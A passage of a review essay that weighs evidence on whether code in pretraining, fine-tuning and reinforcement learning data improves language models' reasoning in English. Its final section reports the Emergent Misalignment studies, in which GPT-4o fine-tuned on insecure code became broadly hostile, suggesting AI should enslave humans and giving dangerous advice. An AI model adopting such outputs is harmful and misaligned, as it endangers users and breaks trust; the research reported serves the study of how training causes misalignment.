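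Performance on two tasks improved as soon as the mixture contained any code. These were bAbI, which asks questions about very short stories, such as where a person is after several moves, and WebNLG, which asks for a description of structured data. The researchers suggest that code taught the models to keep track of a changing state over long stretches of text. This explanation is close to the conjecture about GPT-3.5, but it rests on two of the 19 tasks.

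The paper's experiments with repeated text make its main result less surprising. Models trained four times on a quarter of the text scored as well as models trained once on all of it. Replacing half of the text with code was harmless, but in a setting where fresh text helped little more than repeated text. The tests don't show that code helped more on average than repeating text would have.

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the size, design, training data and benchmark scores of 92 existing open models from 2019 to 2024. They trained a program to predict each model's scores from the other information, then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. More code in the training data was associated with higher scores on HumanEval (programming) and lower scores on four language benchmarks, including ARC Challenge (school science) and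 Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). When code made up more than 20 to 25 percent of the training data, the gains in programming came with clear losses in language.

Their best-known figure, 15 to 25 percent code, is a compromise between programming and language. For language alone, the best share was about 8 percent. The paper contradicts this in its review of earlier work, which gives 15 to 25 percent as the optimum for natural-language reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained their own 460-million-parameter models to check the figures. The results largely confirmed both, although each model stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned training.

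The analysis of the 92 models also can't separate the effect of code from the effects of whatever else changed with it. For example, a developer who includes a lot of code may also choose better web pages, or may care less about language benchmarks.

### Different kinds of common sense

An average can hide opposite effects on tasks that look alike. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures with 25, 35 or 45 percent code. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between the share of code and accuracy. These are the results for the larger models:

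| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing how an everyday scene continues | −0.94 or −0.80 |
| PIQA | physical properties of everyday objects | −0.77 |
| MNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | −0.68 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | −0.53 |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | +0.24 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | +0.25 |
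| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | +0.35 |
| SIQA | why people act and feel as they do | +0.51 |

The paper gives two values for HellaSwag. Fan and colleagues interpret the pattern as a loss of physical common sense and a gain in social and abstract reasoning. They suggest that code contains little information about how objects behave, but that its logical structure may help with abstract reasoning.

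Only the losses on HellaSwag, PIQA and MNLI are well supported. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the correlations for the QNLI loss and all the gains are weaker than that. The correlations also don't show how many points a model gained or lost. As the share of code rose from 25 to 45 percent, web text also fell from 65 to 25 percent, and reference material such as Wikipedia and scientific papers rose from 10 to 30 percent. HellaSwag and PIQA scores may have fallen because the models were trained on less web text about everyday life, and social reasoning may have improved because of the added reference material.

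Some of these differences lasted. After further training on instructions, the nine models ranked almost exactly as before on HellaSwag (a correlation of 0.99).

Other results varied with model size. The correlation between code and MNLI fell from 0.12 at 240 million parameters to −0.68 at 1 billion. Choosing web pages for their educational value raised accuracy on sentence-inference tasks by 5.0 points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 in the larger ones. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test data mixtures at several model sizes rather than rely on small experiments alone.

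### Code as a first language

These studies mostly add code to the training data of models that also learn a great deal of English. The opposite experiment would train a model on programs first and then measure how well it learns something else.

The nearest thing in Petty and colleagues' study is the model with 90 percent code, which saw about 119 billion tokens of code and 13 billion of English. The fitted lines predict these scores:

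| Test | No code | 90% code |
|---|---|---|
| Logical forms, known phrases in new positions | 19% | 32% |
| Active to passive sentences | 89% | 52% |
| General knowledge | 25% | 17% |

A model trained mostly on code is thus better at producing structured output from English and much worse at rewriting English. However, its training data mixed code and English from the beginning, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when code comes first.

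In *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?*, Madasu and Srivastava (2022) tested CodeBERT, a small model trained on six programming languages, on tasks that have little to do with language or programming. They fine-tuned it to recognise palindromes, anagrams, words without repeated letters and words made of two identical halves, and to find the mean and median of a list of numbers. For comparison, they fine-tuned a network with random weights and two models trained on English, one on simple sentences and one on Amazon reviews. The table shows average accuracy after fine-tuning on different numbers of examples. Guessing would score about 37 percent.

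| Examples | CodeBERT | English sentences | Amazon reviews | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 37% | 38% | 37% | 39% |
| 640 | 69% | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| 1,280 | 92% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 91% | 91% | 64% |

CodeBERT learned these tasks from far fewer examples than the other models. This could mean that code teaches a model to compare symbols precisely, which all four word tasks require. But the English models were trained on small collections of text (about a million sentences and half a million reviews), and CodeBERT was probably trained on much more. Some of the paper's other comparisons are unusable because it lists identical scores in all fifteen rows for a multilingual model, a Chinese model and a model trained on randomly drawn words, almost certainly by mistake.

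CodeBERT is also a doubtful example of a model that learned code first. Its training data includes English documentation, and its training appears to have started from RoBERTa, a model already trained on English. If so, the results show the effect of adding code to English, as with Code Llama. The tasks also don't test reasoning in natural language, since an anagram is a puzzle about letters.

Work on artificial languages gives the idea some support. Petty and colleagues cite several studies in which training on formal languages with rules for combining parts improved models' ability to combine familiar pieces in new ways. These languages have no comments or meaningful names, so the benefit must come from their structure.

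### Why the results differ

The studies differ in size, in the range of code they cover and in what the code displaced:

| Study | Largest model | Share of code | Effect on the other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2.6 billion | 0 and about 37% | similar amount |
| Petty and colleagues, competitive | 374 million | 0 to 90% | less English |
| Petty and colleagues, additive | 374 million | 0 to 50% | same amount |
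| Muennighoff and colleagues | 4.2 billion | ten shares, some above 50% | less English |
| Liu and colleagues | 110 billion | whatever developers chose | varied freely |
| Fan and colleagues | 1 billion | 25 to 45% | less web text, more reference works |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different shares of code. If language tasks do best with about 8 percent code, as Liu and colleagues found, all of Fan and colleagues' mixtures contain too much, and code will mostly look harmful. Ma and colleagues tested only two shares, so they could not have seen a peak.

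The effect of code also depends on what it replaces. In a programming experiment, *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, Rubin (2026) kept 70 percent of the training data as ordinary Python and varied the rest between coding instructions and artificial exercises. After fine-tuning, the model given only exercises in that remaining part solved 15.9 percent of HumanEval tasks in at least one of 20 attempts, compared with 16.5 percent for a model trained on Python alone and 19.5 percent for one given only instructions. With a quarter exercises and three quarters instructions, the figure was 22.6 percent. Replacing some of the instructions with exercises therefore improved the score, while replacing all of them lowered it. Similarly, a token of code may be more useful than a token from a web page the model has already seen three times, but less useful than one from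 a new page.

The tests differ too. Petty and colleagues fine-tuned their models on some tasks and tested them on others without any examples. Muennighoff and colleagues averaged over 19 tasks, which would hide a gain on one task offset by a loss on another. Liu and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy for their own small models. If code helps with structure and displaces facts, it would raise scores on a benchmark of logical forms and lower them on a benchmark of facts.

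None of these studies separated code from the English inside it. Petty and colleagues left comments in the code, and they suspect that having English descriptions next to the programs may be an important part of any benefit. In that case, code would help partly because it is a good source of carefully explained steps.

### Evidence from larger models

The largest models in the controlled experiments have 4.2 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues' collection includes models with up to 110 billion, but few above 50 billion and none that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The conjecture about GPT-3.5 concerned much larger models than any trained for such experiments, and Fan and colleagues' results show that an effect can change sign between two small model sizes.

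Developers' choices are only weak evidence about whether code improves reasoning in natural language. Beam and K2-Horizon trained on data with at least three times the 8 percent share of code that Liu and colleagues found best for language. But developers who want a model to write software have good reason to include that much code even if it does nothing for the model's English or makes it slightly worse.

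The harm from replacing text with code may well be smaller at that scale. Beam was trained on about 15 trillion tokens that are not code, more than 100 times as many tokens as Petty and colleagues' competitive models were trained on in total, so it is unlikely to be short of English. High-quality text is also limited, so beyond some point developers who don't add more code have to repeat the same text or use worse text. Muennighoff and colleagues' results suggest that code is then a reasonable substitute. But the benefit of code could shrink as well, because a large model may learn to combine familiar pieces from English alone.

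The experiments also don't test whether models can write their own chains of thought, the ability that started the discussion. Petty and colleagues and Fan and colleagues scored direct answers, and Ma and colleagues supplied the chain of thought themselves. Small models write poor chains of thought, so a fair test needs larger ones, which would be expensive but feasible. Copet and colleagues measured the effect of execution traces by varying only the last part of their smaller models' training. The same design could measure whether training on code improves reasoning in English, by giving some versions code and others fresh English text.

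## Which properties of code data carry over in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The pretraining experiments did not settle whether any benefit came from the programs or from the English inside them. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples, makes it easier to tell. Each run takes so little compute that researchers can make a dozen versions of the same examples, each lacking one property of code, and compare the resulting models. But every model in these experiments was pretrained on a lot of code, so the results show what a little more code adds, which may differ from what the models learned from code in pretraining.

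### One program in thirteen versions

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, ran 3,331 experiments of this kind on 14 base models with up to 8 billion parameters. They collected programming instructions that don't depend on any one language and had GPT-4o-mini answer them in ten languages, using only code. This gave 120,000 examples, 12,000 per language. For comparison, they took 120,000 pairs of English instructions and answers from an existing collection, leaving out everything about coding. The two sets therefore cover different subjects.

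They first compared four versions of each model: without fine-tuning, fine-tuned on code, fine-tuned on English, and fine-tuned on half of each. One of the two versions trained on code came first on 64 percent of the English and general knowledge tasks, 86 percent of the mathematics and code understanding tasks, and every code generation task. Code's advantage on English tasks is modest, because one of those two versions would come first half the time if all four were equally good.

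The researchers then changed the code in thirteen ways and fine-tuned the models on each version. One of the paper's examples is a Python program that deletes the vowels from a word and puts a dot before each remaining letter, so that `Tour` becomes `.t.r`. Its central part is:

```python
for char in input_string:
    if char not in vowels:
        result.append('.' + char.lower())
```

The next table shows parts of the program in eight of the versions. Waheed and colleagues call a change semantic if it affects names, keywords or comments, and structural if it affects the layout or the notation.

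| Version | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | `if var_4 not in var_2:` | semantic |
| Nonsense keywords | `garply i not in baz` | semantic |
| Absurd comments | `# TODO: handle quantum vowels` | semantic |
| No spaces or line breaks | `result.append('.'+char.lower())` | structural |
| Pseudocode | `IF not vowel THEN append '.'+lowercase` | structural |
| Flowchart | `[Read char] → {Vowel?} → [Append '.'+lower]` | structural |
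| Invented language | `glorf add '.' ⊕ lower(chr)` | structural |
| Steps in English | Append '.' before consonants and convert to lowercase | structural |

Nearly every change to the code made the fine-tuned models perform worse than models fine-tuned on the intact code. Structural changes did more harm than semantic ones, especially in mathematics and programming, and the gap was clearer in larger models. The paper shows these differences in bar charts for each model but gives no overall figure for their size.

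The structural and semantic groups don't quite match their names. Four of the five structural versions replace the programming language altogether, while nonsense keywords count as semantic even though no parser would accept the resulting program. A model trained to produce flowcharts will naturally do worse on tests that require a program. That can't explain the losses in mathematics, which Waheed and colleagues attribute to a reliance on formatting and layout.

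The results are clearer when grouped by how much of the code's form survives. On tasks other than writing code, pseudocode and flowcharts often did as well as the original programs, and sometimes better, with far fewer tokens. Numbered steps in English generally did worst, even though they describe the same algorithm in the same order. The benefit therefore seems to come from a compact notation that makes loops and branches visible, which need not be a real programming language.

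Models also learned from code that a person would find useless. Fine-tuning on code with nonsense keywords, misplaced comments or an invented language often worked as well as fine-tuning on code with milder changes, such as removed comments, and it was not far behind fine-tuning on intact code. The researchers suggest that the models exploit regular patterns that remain in the damaged code. A simpler explanation is that most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, and two passes through 120,000 examples change the model too little for the quality of the code to matter much. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

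The scores for writing code need particular caution because nobody ran the programs. Small models trained on damaged code often failed to write executable code, so GPT-4o-mini wrote a marking scheme for each task and scored each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini had also written the training answers and six of the thirteen altered versions, so a high score may partly reflect similarity to its own style. It can also miss errors such as a wrong sign when it reads a program without running it.

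Waheed and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one programming language at a time. Python often gave the best results on English tasks, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics. Python, PHP, JavaScript and TypeScript consistently trailed the lower-level languages in mathematics, perhaps because lower-level code is more explicit. The differences between languages were small overall.

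### How complicated the programs are

*Not All Code Is Equal* (Twist, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn more from complicated intact programs than from simple ones. It measured complexity by the number of logical lines and by cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through a program. The function `f` has one such path, and `total` has two because its loop can either continue or stop.

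The researchers built one collection from competition problems that each had many accepted solutions. They picked five solutions per problem, from the least to the most complex, so that complexity varied while the task stayed the same. In a second collection, the more complex programs solved different problems from the simpler ones. Each level of complexity had 8,087 examples, as did a mixture of all five levels and a set of ordinary English conversations. The researchers fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on six benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

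Fine-tuning on code often beat fine-tuning on English, but some sets of code made a model worse. Accuracy usually peaked at a middle level of complexity. Training on a single level of complexity beat training on a mixture of levels in 83 percent of the experiments, which Twist and colleagues take as a reason to match the complexity of the code to the model.

Chance alone would produce that figure. Each experiment compares six sets of code, five single levels and a mixture. If only noise separated them, the mixture would come first one time in six, and at least one single level would beat it the other 83 percent of the time. The peak in the middle is also weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the five levels are neither the lowest nor the highest. A better test would choose the best level for a model on some benchmarks and check whether it is also best on others.

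### Predicting inputs and outputs in English

Both of these studies train models to write code or something like it. Another approach uses programs to generate problems and trains the model on reasoning in English. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CODEI/O*, did this on a large scale:

1. Collect about 810,000 code files and have a language model, DeepSeek-V2.5, rewrite each as a function with a short description and a separate program that generates inputs.
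2. Run the functions on these inputs to get the true outputs. About 455,000 files passed this stage and gave 3.5 million examples.
3. Show DeepSeek-V2.5 the function, its description and either the input or the output, and record how it works out the missing half in English.
4. Train a model on these answers, and then on 1.18 million ordinary instructions.

One function finds the smallest number of coins that make up an amount. In the answer for 25 with coins of 1, 4 and 7, three 7s leave 4, which one more coin covers, so the output is 4. The answer to the reverse task starts from the output 4 and tries several amounts before reaching 13, which needs four coins when the coins are 1, 2 and 5.

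Li and colleagues compared this with training the same models on the ordinary instructions alone, and with training them first on either 7.7 million files of raw educational Python or 3.5 million questions and answers from the web, then on the instructions. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks. Three of these test the skill that the method trains, which is predicting what a program returns or which input it needs. Each cell in the table therefore gives the average gain over instructions alone on all 14 benchmarks and on the other 11. In CodeI/O++, DeepSeek-V2.5 is told when an answer was wrong and tries again, and the training text contains both attempts.

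| Model | Raw Python | Web questions | CodeI/O | CodeI/O++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.5 | 2.4, 2.1 | 2.9, 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3, −0.2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 1.9, 0.9 | 2.8, 1.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.0, −0.2 | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.9, 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.4, 0.9 | 2.0, 1.3 |

Raw Python barely helped, although it was the largest of these sets. This agrees with the controlled experiments in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), where adding code to the training corpus greatly improved programming but had a limited effect on reasoning in other domains. CodeI/O beat the web questions on the full set of benchmarks for every model. But the two were level on the 11 other benchmarks for Llama and Gemma, so much of CodeI/O's lead for those two models comes from tests that resemble its training.

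The web answers also came from weaker models than DeepSeek-V2.5. Li and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-V2.5 answer the same 3.5 million web questions, which gave the closest match to CodeI/O in the amount and quality of text. The new answers improved the results for Qwen and Llama, but both models' averages over all 14 benchmarks remained below those with CodeI/O. For Llama, the old answers had already matched CodeI/O on the 11 other benchmarks, so the new ones may well have beaten CodeI/O on those.

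A further experiment with Qwen varied what the training examples contained:

| The model sees | The model learns to write | Average over 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| (instructions only, no first stage) | | 54.8 |
| Description | Program | 54.9 |
| Description and input or output | Reasoning | 56.8 |
| Description, program, and input or output | Reasoning | 57.2 |

Training the model on reasoning without showing it the program gave most of the benefit. Training it to write the program gave almost none, but that set had far fewer examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair. About half of DeepSeek-V2.5's first answers were wrong, but removing them did not help. It gave an average score of 56.5, slightly less than the 56.7 from a random half of the data.

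These results seem to contradict Waheed and colleagues' finding that English steps were the least useful version of the code, but the two kinds of English differ. A list of steps describes what a program does in general, while an answer in CodeI/O works out what happens to particular values. Li and colleagues' results suggest that practice in working through particular values carries over to other reasoning, and that programs mostly supply varied problems for this practice.

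### Hiding the program in a story

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, went further and removed the program from view entirely. They suspected that a model which recognises a programming problem recalls a familiar solution instead of reasoning. Their method, MIMIC, starts from a problem on the contest site Codeforces and a program that solves it:

1. A language model reduces the problem to its mathematical core.
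2. It wraps the core in a story based on a passage of educational text.
3. It studies the branches of the program and chooses inputs that take different paths.
4. It adds commands to the program that print intermediate values. The researchers run the program, and the language model writes a solution in English around the printed values.

For example, the function `total` could become a word problem about a beekeeper who fills one jar of honey on the first day and two more each day than the day before. The problem is to find how many jars she has filled after four days. The program prints the running totals 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the written solution explains how each total follows from the one before. The numbers come from running the program, so the language model that writes the explanation doesn't have to calculate them. In CodeI/O, by contrast, DeepSeek-V2.5 worked out the values itself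 and was often wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used about 114,000 of these examples for fine-tuning and about 10,000 problems for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the kind of attempt that earned a reward more likely. The table gives the average score on five general benchmarks, which test school science, mixed reasoning puzzles, graduate science, general knowledge, and reading with arithmetic. In cells with two numbers, the first is the score after fine-tuning and the second is the score after reinforcement learning. The averages leave out a sixth benchmark, which seems to come from MIMIC's own pipeline.

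| Model | Before | Raw contest problems | Mathematics data | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 48.4, 58.8 | 63.7, 61.0 | 65.2, 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 44.2, 60.9 | 64.2, 61.8 | 65.1, 66.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.4 | 43.0, 48.6 | 53.8, 51.9 | 53.3, 51.6 |

MIMIC raised every average by one to four points, while the raw contest problems lowered them all. MIMIC's advantage is smaller against the mathematics data, which is the nearest thing to a text control. After fine-tuning, it led by 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, and trailed by 0.5 for the DeepSeek model. Its larger lead after reinforcement learning came mostly from DROP, a test of reading with arithmetic. There, training on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 50.5 to 39.9, while MIMIC raised it to 58.3. Without DROP, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.3 for Qwen3-8B. Zhang and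 colleagues did not test an equal amount of general English reasoning. They compared MIMIC with five rival methods, but two of these have the same listed scores as the raw contest problems, probably by mistake.

The evidence for the suspicion about recall is mixed. A Qwen3 model started writing code on 38.7 percent of contest problems in their original form and got 23.8 percent of all the problems right. When the same problems were told as stories, it wrote code on 0.7 percent and got 42.2 percent right. But where it wrote no code, it still got only 27.2 percent of the originals right, compared with 42.4 percent of the stories. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the stories are easier to follow.

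MIMIC helped with tasks that require following exact rules, which language models often get wrong. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 22 to 40 percent on maze navigation and from 26.2 to 39.5 percent on string manipulation, though the training data included neither kind of test.

The printed values can also be used for rewards in reinforcement learning. A reward for the right final answer gives no credit to a solution that fails at the last step, so Zhang and colleagues rewarded each solution for the share of the program's intermediate values that it reached. Qwen3-8B's general average, which includes MIMIC's own benchmark, was 60.2 before training, 63.8 with rewards for final answers and 65.2 with rewards for intermediate values. Rewards from two published models that score the steps of a mathematical solution gave lower averages, 61.4 and 62.1.

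### Learning from the history of software

*SWE-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to real software repair. The training data are changes that programmers made to open-source projects and the problem reports that prompted them. A Llama 3 model reads a report and the code, reasons about the fault, and writes a change. Its reward depends mainly on how closely the text of its change resembles the programmers' change.

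This reward needs no tests and no working copy of the software, so it applies to far more examples than a reward based on running the repaired code. But it is crude, because an equally good repair with different text gets less than the full reward.

The resulting model also improved on five kinds of task outside its training: writing functions, using libraries, predicting what code does, mathematics, and general language understanding. A version trained by ordinary fine-tuning got worse on these tasks on average. Three of the five are programming tasks, so only the results on mathematics and general language understanding are evidence of transfer beyond code. The comparison also tests the training method more than the data. We would need a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on English problems to know whether software repair is especially useful, or whether any long practice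 at reasoning before answering would have the same effect.

### Insecure code and conduct outside programming

Code can also affect a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to reasoning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaws. One answer copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change it. A later article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiments and follows them up. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user.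 The rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

To find the cause, the researchers trained three sets of control models. One learned from secure code and another was trained to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of the three showed similar behaviour. The third control is the most informative because the programs were identical and only the apparent reason for writing them differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that a model learns the intention that the examples imply. Giving flawed code to an unsuspecting user implies an intent to harm, and the model generalises from that.

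The effect does not require code. GPT-4o showed it after training on sequences of numbers, such as 666, written by a model instructed to be evil, and other researchers found rates of up to 40 percent after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. The form of the training data still matters, because models trained on insecure code misbehaved more often when they had to answer in the format of Python. A base model, which has had no training as an assistant, also gave harmful answers after training on insecure code when the questions were placed inside a program. The effect therefore does not require assistant training, but it remains unclear why a narrow habit spreads so widely.
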